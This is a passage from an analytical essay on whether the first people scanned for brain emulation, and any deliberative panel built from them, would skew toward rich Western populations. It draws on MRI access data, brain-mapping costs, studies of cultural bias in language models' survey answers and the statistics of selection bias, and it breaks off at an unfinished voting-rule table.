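In 2018, 16 West African countries with 373 million people had 84 MRI scanners between them, or 0.23 per million people. The United States has about 39 per million and Japan about 55, according to Jones, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in *Low field, high impact*. *Repeatable tract-based diffusion metrics on a portable 64 mT MRI* reports that Ghana and Nigeria had 72 of the 84 machines, while Benin, Liberia, Mali, Niger and Sierra Leone had none. *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa* gives continental averages, which hide such gaps between countries, of 1.06 scanners per million people in Africa, 4.31 in Asia and 19.73 in Europe. It also notes that most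 advanced scanners in Ghana and Tanzania are near the largest cities.

A standard machine costs more than a million dollars, but Jones and colleagues consider the running costs an even greater obstacle. The machine needs a shielded room, cooling, a reliable electricity supply and trained staff. Over ten years, the total comes to many times the purchase price. Hospitals often receive a scanner with a short service contract and can't afford to renew it, and the broken machine ends up in what the team calls a "medical equipment graveyard".

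The gap in access to scanners remains after four decades. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reported in 2025 that scanner numbers had risen quickly in most of its members, though Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico were still far below its average. The differences are greater outside the organization. According to *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings*, in 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency counted about 126 MRI units in all low-income countries and 32,814 in high-income ones.

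One reason is that manufacturers improved MRI scanners instead of making them cheap. In the late 20th century they sold simpler scanners with weaker magnets. Companies and researchers then moved to superconducting magnets, which gave sharper pictures and faster scans but made the machines more expensive to buy and run. Engineers have recently returned to weak magnets and built much smaller scanners, but many of these still cost over $300,000 and need maintenance by the manufacturer. Jones and colleagues describe a portable scanner that staff couldn't move between floors because the hospital had no elevator.

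A scanner for emulation would probably develop the same way at first. Its makers would have good reason to spend the first savings on capturing more of the brain, since an inaccurate emulation might be useless.

### What brain mapping costs, and where it happens

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals. The costs below come from *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The last two are projections that assume software will soon do most of the checking that people now do by hand.

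| Brain | State of the wiring map | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete for about ten animals, the first in 1986 | About $16,500 per neuron for the first |
| Fruit fly | Complete for a few animals | About $100 per neuron in recent projects |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Over $10 million for one project, which also recorded the living brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain | Low hundreds of millions of dollars for a first whole brain |
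| Human | One cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain | About $100 billion for a first whole brain, then tens of billions each |

Researchers would also need recordings of the living brain, and nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings of the roundworm cover roughly half of its 300 or so neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that recordings in humans take place only in clinical settings and reach tiny parts of the brain. These recordings therefore come from patients who already have a medical reason to have electrodes in their heads.

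Schons expects the first convincing human emulation in the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but thinks it could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. The Allen Institute, an American research organization, also says human emulation is probably a few decades away. Schons doubts AI will shorten the wait dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue, and its speed is limited by chemistry.

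At these prices, personal wealth would hardly affect who gets scanned. Even at $10 billion a brain, scanning a panel of a hundred people would cost a trillion dollars. Only a few governments and companies could pay, and they would decide whom to scan. Cost would exclude countries and institutions first, and individuals only after the price had fallen enormously.

Most of the work Schons describes is American. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus are mapping the zebrafish brain, and a group at Berkeley built a working model of how a fly's brain responds to sugar. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, commissioned a study of what a complete map of the mouse brain would require.

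The largest simulation, however, is Chinese. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The team had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan too coarse to show single cells. The scan was of one of the researchers. The simulation was a test of computing power and did not emulate him, so his brain was as good as any. But the team chose its subject the same way as Wundt's laboratory, where psychologists used each other as subjects because they were available.

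Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic. Researchers would have to combine data from many people to fill the gaps, so the emulation would not preserve anyone's memories and personality. It could hardly deliberate on anyone's behalf, and its moral intuitions might not be those of any actual person. The same filters would still affect whose data researchers used.

### Who could undergo a destructive scan

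Current methods of mapping a brain destroy it, which affects who could be scanned. Suppose a scan has a 10 percent chance of working, and success would give a person the equivalent of 50 more years of life, so that a scan adds five years on average. A healthy 40-year-old who would otherwise live another 40 years would lose 35 years on average by being scanned, while a patient with six months left would gain four and a half. An ethics committee would probably reason in a similar way and refuse the healthy volunteer. Selection would then favor people close to death, most of whom are old.

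Some dying people would be unsuitable because dementia, strokes and brain tumors damage what the scan is meant to record. Brain tissue also begins to decay soon after death, so a team would have to be ready with preservatives. The easiest candidates would be patients in a hospital near the laboratory who have an illness that spares the brain and whose doctors can predict roughly when they will die. If somebody died suddenly in a village a day's drive away, the team would not arrive in time.

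Brain banks, which store donated brains for research, need consent from the donor or the family and must collect the brain soon after death, so a person who lives far from any bank can't easily become a donor. Cheaper freezers and microscopes do little to help, because the obstacles are distance and time.

Law would matter most if a good emulation required starting the scan before the person died. Most countries would treat that as killing. The countries that allow doctors to help a patient die are mostly Western, so the first legal scans of living people might take place almost entirely in the West, even if the technology existed elsewhere.

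On some questions, a panel of old people would be skewed in the opposite direction from psychology's student samples. The oldest British people, for example, are less accepting of homosexuality than the country as a whole, which puts them closer to opinion in most of Asia and Africa. That would bring the panel's average closer to the world's on this question, but for reasons that have little to do with how people in Lagos or Jakarta think about it.

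Once the procedure was safer but still risky, healthy volunteers might be able to enroll, and the most risk-tolerant would come first. They might resemble the technology enthusiasts who chose to visit the Moral Machine website. For some questions, this would be worse than a skew in age or nationality, because the volunteers would be selected for the same trait the panel was supposed to measure. For example, a panel might have to decide whether humanity should accept a small chance of ruin in exchange for a much better future. People who had risked their lives on an experimental scan would probably be too willing to say yes.

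### Hanson's account of useful workers

Robin Hanson, a critic of the long reflection, expected employers to choose who would be scanned first. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined that people would learn to copy brains before they could build machines with human-level intelligence. Emulations would be valuable workers, so investors would pay to create them. Some people would volunteer even if the scan destroyed their brains. The first emulations might have only crude artificial eyes and hands, so they would start with work such as mathematics or writing novels.

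Copies of a few people could dominate, as Hanson showed with the example of a contract lawyer. An investor lends the money for a copy of her, including the computer it runs on, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. She agrees to another copy as long as it can earn enough to find its life worth living. As the copies multiply, wages fall to the lowest level that any such lawyer will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers could be copies of her.

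Hanson developed the idea in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* summarizes the book's suggestions about who would be copied and what they would value. About a thousand families of copies would dominate, each descended from one person. Employers would favor people who were intelligent, conscientious, outgoing and emotionally stable. Men might outnumber women, because workaholics are more often men. Most emulations would have a mental age of 40 to 50 or more, when Hanson thinks workers are most productive. The values of billions of emulations would therefore come from only about a thousand people.

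That group would certainly be educated, but it may not keep WEIRD values. Hanson expects competition to leave emulations poor. He points out that people in poor countries today put more weight on hard work, authority, religion and self-sacrifice, and he thinks emulations might become more like them, or more like people in Eastern countries. In that case, selection would begin with an elite, and hardship would then change its values. Oesterheld expects governments to regulate emulations more than Hanson does, and thinks these arguments should shift anyone's estimates by a few percentage points at most.

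The account also depends on emulations arriving before AI that can do the same work. AI has advanced much faster than emulation since 1994. If machines can do the mathematics and the legal work, employers have little reason to spend billions copying a lawyer. The people who paid for scans would then have other motives, such as medical research, a longer life or assembling a panel. Some might look for people with a talent for philosophy.

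### Why access could be wider

Prices could fall much faster than they have so far. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust's study put the cost of a complete mouse map at more than $7 billion, nearly all of it for people to check the tracing of neurons. Three years later, Schons put it in the low hundreds of millions. Swelling the tissue lets an ordinary light microscope resolve it, and tagging each neuron with its own combination of colors makes the neurons easier to trace. New software from Google cuts the checking about eightyfold. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at the lower price, but the estimate fell at least twentyfold in three years, so it is hard to predict future prices with confidence.

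Costs still have a long way to fall, however. At one cent per neuron, a ten-thousandth of the recent figure for small animals, mapping a human brain would cost about a billion dollars. Bringing that down to $100,000 would require the cost per neuron to fall by a factor of nearly 10,000 again. Even then, most people in the world could not pay for it themselves. Mobile phones reached most of humanity within a few decades, but a person can buy a phone and carry it home. Emulation would be more like MRI, which needs a building, a power supply and specialists.

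A better reason for optimism is that a panel doesn't need wide access to scanners. A hospital system has to serve millions of patients, but a panel's organizer might want to scan only a few hundred people. If each scan costs billions, flying someone in from Benin adds almost nothing to the total. The shortage of scanners in West Africa would then not justify leaving West Africans off the panel.

Moving dying patients across borders would be hard, but the project could bring the preservatives to them. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that once researchers have chemically fixed a brain, they can take as long as they like to cut and image it. A public program could therefore train teams in many countries to preserve and store donors' brains, then later draw lots to decide whose to scan first. The organizers would need to decide on this years before the first scan, because they couldn't scan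 people who had died unpreserved.

Governments and researchers have made similar efforts in genetics. The American program All of Us set out to recruit people of many ancestries and has data on 633,540 participants, according to *Shared trans-ancestry architecture of HLA-mediated disease risk in the All of Us*. All of Us draws only on the United States, but there are also large projects in Mexico, Peru, Qatar and several African countries. Deliberate recruitment can work, but it depends on continued political support. Navoly warns that recent cuts to American funding for research on diversity could undo some of the progress.

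### Which letters of WEIRD the evidence supports

Of the WEIRD traits, *rich* and *industrialized* have the best support as predictors of who could be scanned first. MRI scanners, genetic databases and brain-mapping laboratories are concentrated in wealthy industrial economies, and falling costs have so far expanded research there more than they have moved it elsewhere. This pattern applies to countries more than to individuals, since a poor patient in a Boston hospital might be easier to scan than a millionaire in Niger.

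The case that the first people scanned would be *educated* is more indirect. Employers would select for education, and so would researchers who started with themselves and their colleagues. But if the first candidates were dying patients, chosen mainly because their brains were intact and they were near the laboratory, education might matter much less.

Whether the first people scanned would be *Western* depends on who builds the scanners. Genetic studies strongly suggest that they would be, and so does the present location of most emulation research. But Japan has more MRI scanners per person than any other OECD country, and the largest brain simulation comes from Shanghai. In a leading database of research on how genes affect people's response to drugs, 28 percent of participants are East Asian, more than East Asians' share of the world's population. With several decades to go, China could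 easily take the lead. A first panel of urban Chinese graduates and their parents would be educated and fairly rich but not Western.

It would not obviously be more representative. Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure of cultural distance places Nigeria and India closer to the United States than to China, and Egypt and Indonesia closer to China.

There is almost no evidence that democracy itself, the D in WEIRD, would make a country's people more likely to be scanned first. Most of the countries with good access are democracies, but they are also rich, and Qatar has built a national health database though it is not a democracy. Laws on assisted dying are the only filter that might favor democracies directly.

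The people most likely to be missing would be much the same under American or Chinese leadership. The drug-response database underrepresents two groups that together make up more than two fifths of humanity. Central and South Asians are about 27 percent of the world's population but 2 percent of participants, and sub-Saharan Africans are about 16 percent of the population but less than 2 percent of participants.

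## Language models as a case where the skew has recurred

Language models allow a closer comparison than genetic databases or MRI scanners because they can answer moral questions. The history of those databases and scanners can suggest who would be missing from a panel, but not how the panel's answers would change. Language models are programs that learn to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Much of that text comes from the internet, so it over-represents people who can read and write, have internet access, and publish where AI companies can easily collect it.

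People nevertheless describe these systems as human-like without saying which humans they mean. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on some professional and academic tests. The economist John Horton called language models "implicit computational models of humans", and some social scientists proposed using them in place of human participants. Atari, Xue and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, collected these descriptions in *Which Humans?* (2023) and tested which people such a model resembles.

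### An early test against 65 national samples

The team put World Values Survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as a national survey would. They compared its answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 national samples. Overall, the model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. It was farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

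For each country, the team correlated people's average answers with the model's across all the variables. A high correlation meant that the model and the country's people tended to give high and low answers to the same questions. The team then compared these correlations with each country's cultural distance from the United States, using Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure. The main result was a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries with both figures. The model resembled people less the farther their country was culturally from the United States, and this distance accounted for about half of the variation between countries.

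Two further tasks gave similar results. In one, the model chose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies more often pair things of the same kind (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, the model listed ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am...". Like WEIRD people describing themselves, the model's average person mostly named personal traits and seldom mentioned family ties or social roles.

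This model is now several generations old, as is GPT-3.5 Instruct, which Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tested in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), partly because newer models refused more questions. They scored 64 countries and territories on each letter of WEIRD separately. National income was the best predictor of how well the model matched a country's people, followed by whether the country was Western. Education, industrialization and democracy did not significantly improve the prediction. The model matched Russia and much of East Asia fairly well, which supports the earlier conclusion that *rich* may be a safer prediction than *Western* for an early panel.

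It is less certain that internet access caused the skew. The share of a country's population online did not significantly explain why the model matched rich or Western countries better. A country's internet freedom rating, which covers censorship and obstacles to access, explained part of the difference. Qi and colleagues could not examine the training text, and they suspect some of the bias came from the people companies paid to rate the model's answers.

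### Newer models

The skew has persisted in much newer models. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with Europeans. They used the European Social Survey instead of the World Values Survey because the latter and its published results probably appear many times in the models' training data. The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, a gap equivalent to about one point per question on a scale from 0 to 10.

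Within Europe, the models were also closer to people with more education, higher incomes and less religion. They matched Muslims least of any social group. The survey asked about homosexuality and same-sex couples, and most models either refused those questions or supported equal rights, which may explain part of the religious gap. When the team reweighted each country to have the same social make-up, the differences between countries hardly shrank. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, however, nationality mattered much less for most models.

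People who spent the most time online and people who spent the least both matched the models well. One would expect the first match if heavy users had written more of the training text, but the second is hard to explain by internet access alone.

Chinese companies now make some of the leading models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models the six-foundation moral questionnaire that Atari had helped develop and 19 World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable. On both sets of questions, all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The Chinese models leaned slightly less toward American answers than the American models did on the World Values Survey, but not on the moral questionnaire. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference.

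Americans may be easier to match on the moral questionnaire, but that would explain only part of the models' lean toward them. Even the average of the Chinese participants' own answers was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, but all 20 models leaned toward Americans considerably more than that average did.

### Flattened differences between cultures

Münker (2025) tested whether language models can describe other cultures accurately when asked, even if they lean toward the West by default. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, six freely available models completed the moral questionnaire from the perspective of each of 19 cultures, 50 times per culture. Human answers varied considerably between cultures, especially on authority, loyalty and purity, but the models' answers mostly varied less. A small model from the French company Mistral gave statistically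 indistinguishable answers for the different cultures on 34 of the 36 questions.

However, the smaller of two Qwen models from China did separate the cultures on 34 questions, and it came closer to the human answers than the larger one. All the models did badly on Japan, although Qi and colleagues had found a good match with East Asia using different questions. Münker tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

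Asking in the local language doesn't solve the problem either. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put moral questions to GPT-4o-mini in the languages that survey teams had used in each country. Its answers changed with the language but still matched those of people in WEIRD countries best. They also differed less between WEIRD and other countries than people's answers do. On cheating, bribery and similar acts, its answers condemned nearly everything in every language, and more strongly than people do.

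### Whether the answers belong to any human group

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the people a model resembles. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that models give strongly biased answers with little variation on each topic, but that the direction of the bias changes randomly from one topic to the next. They call this "machine bias". On this view, a model might answer questions about religion like a young Dutch engineer, but its answers about taxes might not resemble anyone's in particular.

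The survey method may also create false resemblances. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of 43 models on questions from an American census survey. The models favored certain positions and labels, such as the answer marked "A". When the researchers shuffled the options, the answers became nearly random. Random answers will look most like those of the group that is most evenly divided, even if the model has learned nothing from that group.

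These findings are good reasons to distrust small differences and single questions, but they don't easily explain the larger pattern. Biases that vary randomly between topics should roughly cancel out over hundreds of questions, and would be unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.70 with cultural distance. Wightman and colleagues also checked how well a hypothetical model that always chose the middle of the scale would match each group, and concluded that such habits did not explain their main results.

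Both views can be partly right, because a model can differ from every human population and still be closer to some than to others. Atari and colleagues themselves found that GPT was unlike any human population on some combinations of questions, although the populations it most resembled were WEIRD.

### Less WEIRD models and human rights

Making a model less WEIRD may have a drawback. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave the World Values Survey to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely the model's answers matched those of the people there, then compared that ranking with the countries' rankings on each WEIRD trait. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD model and BLOOM the least.

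The team used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to judge more than 30,000 pairs of answers and human rights charter articles. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three classified it as conflicting with an article. The table gives the percentage of each tested model's answers that violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. The first column shows how strongly a model's match with a country depended on whether the country was Western, where 0 means not at all.

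| Model | Link with being Western | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights, particularly on gender and equality. BLOOM and Llama-3, for example, gave answers endorsing the statement that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man".

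The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The difference of 2 to 4 points comes from comparing BLOOM and Qwen with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the WEIRDest model, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration, and slightly worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4 may have done best because OpenAI trained it more thoroughly to avoid offensive answers. Five models are too few to separate that explanation from WEIRDness.

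The scoring is also doubtful. When two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and took the disputed ones to an expert, the assessors were right 91 percent of the time, so their error rate was larger than most of the differences between models. They even counted it as a violation when GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, though reporting an abuse doesn't mean approving of it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective and that many of the survey's questions have little to do with rights.

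The human answers are better evidence that representativeness and human rights can conflict. In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A panel that faithfully represented both countries would include members who think wife-beating is sometimes justified. Whether that is a reason to prefer a skewed panel is a separate moral question.

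### Differences between a language model and an emulation

A language model blends the writing of an enormous number of people, whereas an emulation would reproduce one person. A panel of twelve emulations would begin with twelve sets of opinions, including any disagreements among them. By contrast, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers like those of Catholic Europe, and that even when models were told which population to imitate, their answers varied much less than real people's.

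After a model has learned from the text, companies train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Ziaei (2026) measured the effect of this training in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*. She gave models short descriptions of real survey participants from 12 countries, had them predict each person's answers, and compared the spread of the predictions with that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people differed from one another as much as the real ones did.

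Before further training, Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of about 1.2 for both WEIRD and other countries. After training on examples of following instructions, the ratio fell to 0.81 for WEIRD countries and 0.43 for the others. Ziaei then trained a later version on survey answers, which made its predictions more accurate but lowered the ratio for Nigeria to 0.11. This version predicted that every participant would call wife-beating "never justifiable", although Kenyans' answers averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. A smaller Qwen model showed little difference between the two groups of countries, so the effect isn't inevitable.

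The loss of variety outside WEIRD countries therefore began, at least in the Llama model, after it had learned from the original text. The text may still have caused the Western lean in average answers, because a model can vary its answers widely around the wrong average. Emulations would avoid this second source of skew only if nobody altered them after scanning. A company that made its emulations more agreeable before they joined a panel could remove some of the disagreement that recruiters had worked to include.

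Where developers work would probably matter more for emulations than for language models. Chinese companies built models that answer like Americans, perhaps because these models learned from much of the same text as American ones, but a laboratory in Shanghai that scanned local volunteers would get Chinese deliberators. As with language models, developers who start with the people who are easiest to reach will overrepresent some groups and underrepresent others. This skew might be simpler to correct with emulations. Telling GPT-3.5 to answer as an average person from a particular country only slightly improved its match with that country's people, whereas a faithful emulation of a Himba herder would have the herder's own moral views without prompting.

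## How far a skewed panel would move a conclusion

A panel drawn mostly from one part of the world might reach the same verdict as humanity would or the opposite one, depending on how lopsided its membership is, how much people in different regions disagree, and how the panel turns its members' opinions into a decision.

### The arithmetic for two groups

Suppose humanity consists of *insiders*, who are easy to scan, and *outsiders*, meaning everyone else. On a yes-or-no question, the panel's error is:

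error = (insiders' share of the panel − insiders' share of humanity) × (share of insiders who say yes − share of outsiders who say yes)

The error is zero if insiders have their fair share of seats or if the two groups agree. For the librarian's Tuesday survey, the formula gives an error of (1 − 0.2) × (10 − 60), or −40 points.

In this invented example, insiders are 12 percent of humanity, the same share as the people of Western industrialized countries in Arnett's count, but hold 90 of the panel's 100 seats. The table shows how many people would accept each of three practices.

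| Practice | Insiders | Outsiders | Humanity | Panel | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong disagreement | 80% | 30% | 36% | 75% | 39 points |
| Mild disagreement | 55% | 45% | 46% | 54% | 8 points |
| Near agreement | 90% | 85% | 86% | 90% | 4 points |

In the first row, humanity's figure is 0.12 × 80 + 0.88 × 30, and the panel's is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30. Humanity would reject the practice by nearly two to one, while the panel would accept it by three to one. In the second row, the error is only 8 points, but humanity is so evenly split that this is enough to reverse the majority. In the third, the panel slightly overstates support but reaches the same verdict as humanity.

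A skewed panel reverses a majority only when its level of support and humanity's fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. The same panel could therefore be right on most questions and unreliable on the close ones, which are probably the ones people would most want it to settle.

The panel's membership doesn't have to match humanity exactly. If disagreement is strong, the panel would reject the practice as long as insiders held fewer than 40 percent of the seats, which is more than three times their fair share. If it is mild, the panel would reject the practice as long as insiders held fewer than half.

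A real panel would be skewed in several ways at once. If it had too many graduates and too many old people, for example, the two errors could add up or partly cancel.

### Small shares of variation

Most disagreement about values is among people in the same country, but two countries can still vote in opposite directions, as in the divorce example. Two groups rating something on a scale can also reach opposite conclusions, even when only a tenth of the variation lies between them.

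Suppose two equally large groups rate a practice on a scale. Their averages differ by *d*, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of *s*, a measure of how far people typically are from their group's average. Each group's average is *d*/2 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is *d*²/4, and the total variance is *s*² + *d*²/4. If the variance between the groups is a tenth of the total, it is a ninth of the variance within them, so *d*²/4 = *s*²/9, and *d* is two-thirds of *s*.

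If the ratings follow a bell curve and people accept the practice when their rating is above the midpoint between the two averages, 63 percent of the higher-rating group will accept it, compared with 37 percent of the lower-rating group. The ratio is larger for unusually strong views. Ratings at least two standard deviations above the lower group's average are about four times as common in the higher group.

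Unequal group sizes can lower the share further, making the gap look even less important. If one group is 12 percent of humanity and the other 88 percent, the same gap accounts for only about 4.5 percent of the variation. But a panel drawn 90 percent from the smaller group would still be off by about half a within-group standard deviation.

### Meng's identity

In practice nobody knows all the groups that matter. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that doesn't require dividing people into groups:

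error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

- *N* is the size of the population and *n* the size of the panel.
- σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. It is zero if everyone agrees and largest if people are evenly split.
- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being on the panel and holding the opinion.

The formula is exact however the panel's members were chosen, because it only rewrites the difference between two averages. But it assumes that people report their opinions accurately.

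For the practice with strong disagreement, *N* is 8.2 billion and *n* is 100, so the middle term is about 9,055. With 36 percent of humanity in favor, σ is 0.48. An error of 0.39 then requires a correlation of only 0.00009.

The correlation is so small because almost nobody is on the panel. An insider's chance of joining is about one in 11 million, and an outsider's is about one in 720 million. Insiders are 66 times as likely to join, but nearly all of them are still left out, so knowing someone's opinion hardly helps predict whether they are a member. A fair lottery would typically produce a correlation of about 0.00001 by chance, roughly an eighth as large.

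Meng also converts such errors into an *effective sample size*, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate result on average. For this panel, that number is between one and two. On this question, Christiano's panel of one would be nearly as accurate as these hundred people if its member were chosen at random from the world's population.

A panel of 10,000 with the same make-up would still be off by 39 points. But the usual margin of error, which reflects only random sampling error, would shrink from about 8 points to less than 1, so the panel would look much more reliable than it was.

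Meng gives an example from the 2016 American election. He supposed that all the polls together had reached 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, and that 0.95 percent of Donald Trump's supporters had answered, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. The correlation between supporting Trump and answering a poll would be about −0.005, close to his estimate from a real survey. The 2.3 million answers would estimate Trump's support about as accurately as 400 answers from a random sample.

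### The vaccine surveys

Pollsters can seldom check a survey against the truth outside elections, but official counts of Covid vaccinations let them do so in early 2021. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys of American adults. By May, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 answers a week overestimated the share of people with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 answers per round, was 14 points too high. A survey by the polling company Ipsos and the news site Axios, with only about 1,000 answers per round, was about 4 points too high.

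In April, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than ten. Ipsos did better mainly because it recruited by post from a list of home addresses, and gave internet access and tablets to people who had none at home. Before any reweighting, 35 percent of its respondents had no more than a high school education, compared with 39 percent of all adults and 14 percent of respondents in the Census Bureau's survey. But a small sample isn't automatically better. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure.

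Similar errors occurred in India and Germany. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that an Indian survey with about 25,000 answers was less accurate than one with about 2,700. In Germany, 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, and 24 of those overestimated it, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*.

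Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the American Facebook survey, defended it in *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the comparison. They agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to follow trends and compare places. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. They also pointed out that Ipsos had worded its question differently, asking whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine and letting them answer that they had received it themselves. Some of the difference might come from the wording rather than from who took part.

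Their point about ranking applies to a panel too. If a skew raises support for several acts by similar amounts, the panel will overstate support for each but still rank them correctly. This may be true of the trolley problems, which people in different countries rank in the same order.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed that the error can change while people's willingness to take part stays the same. In their invented population, half the people are keen on vaccination and are always twice as likely as the others to be vaccinated. They are also four times as likely to answer the survey, so they make up 80 percent of respondents instead of 50. The error is therefore 0.3 times the gap between the two groups' vaccination rates. When 20 percent of the keen half and 10 percent of the others have had a dose, the error is 3 points. When the figures reach 80 and 40 percent, it is 12 points. In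 the same way, a panel with fixed membership could become more or less accurate as its members changed their minds.

### What reweighting can and can't repair

The organizers of the invented panel could try to correct its verdict by reweighting the votes. Each insider would count as 0.12/0.90, or about 0.13 of a vote, and each outsider as 0.88/0.10, or 8.8 votes. If the members were typical of their groups, the result would be right on average.

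But ten people would now have 88 percent of the votes, and if one outsider changed their mind, the result would move by 8.8 points. Statisticians calculate the effective size of a weighted sample by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here that is 10,000/776, so the panel of 100 has an effective size of about 13, even with no selection bias left.

With strong disagreement, three of the ten outsiders would typically accept the practice, and reweighting would give the correct figure of 36 percent. If five happened to accept it, the reweighted figure would be 54 percent and the majority would reverse. Even if the organizers chose the outsiders by a fair lottery, five or more would accept it in about 15 percent of panels. If they filled all 100 seats by a fair lottery of humanity, fewer than 1 percent of panels would produce a wrong majority.

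Reweighting also can't represent people who are absent from the sample. When Awad and colleagues reweighted their American sample, they had to drop 20 combinations of traits. These covered less than 4 percent of the census data, so leaving them out probably did little harm. A panel without anyone from Africa would leave out a much larger share of humanity.

How far a skewed panel could mislead depends on what is known about the people missing from it. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculated the range of results consistent with a poll when pollsters know nothing about the people who didn't answer. The width of that range equals the missing share of the population. Suppose a panel consists only of insiders, who make up 12 percent of humanity, and 80 percent of them accept a practice. If nothing is known about the outsiders,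 between 9.6 and 97.6 percent of humanity might accept it. If a survey shows that between 20 and 40 percent of outsiders accept it, the range narrows to between 27 and 45 percent, which means most people do not. A rough survey of outsiders could therefore be more useful than adding another thousand insiders to the panel.

Members who are unusual for their group are harder to correct for. Suppose the ten outsiders are all university graduates from large cities, and six of them accept the practice, although only 30 percent of all outsiders do. Reweighting would lower the panel's figure from 78 to 62 percent, still far above the true 36. If nine of the ten accepted it, reweighting would increase the error by raising the figure from 81 to 89 percent. Dominitz and Manski cite an earlier proof that conventional weighting can increase bias in this way.

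*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a 2024 survey of 60,000 American adults whose organizers had picked respondents to match the population on characteristics such as sex and race. The matched sample still underestimated Trump's vote in every state. In Texas, 4,222 answers estimated his vote about as accurately as 19 answers from a random sample would have. The bias mostly disappeared after the organizers reweighted the answers using the actual election result, but that correction isn't available before the vote.

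Bradley and colleagues found the same weakness in the vaccine surveys. The Census Bureau weighted its answers by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Careful recruitment made more difference than the choice of weights. When the team reweighted one round of the Ipsos survey using only age and sex, as the Facebook survey mostly did, the Ipsos estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey.

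### Majorities, supermajorities and vetoes

An error in the panel's figure changes its decision only if that figure and the true one fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acceptance, which depends on the voting rule. The next table applies three rules to the invented panel and to a vote by all of humanity.

| Practice | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | Veto for every member |
|---|---|---|---|
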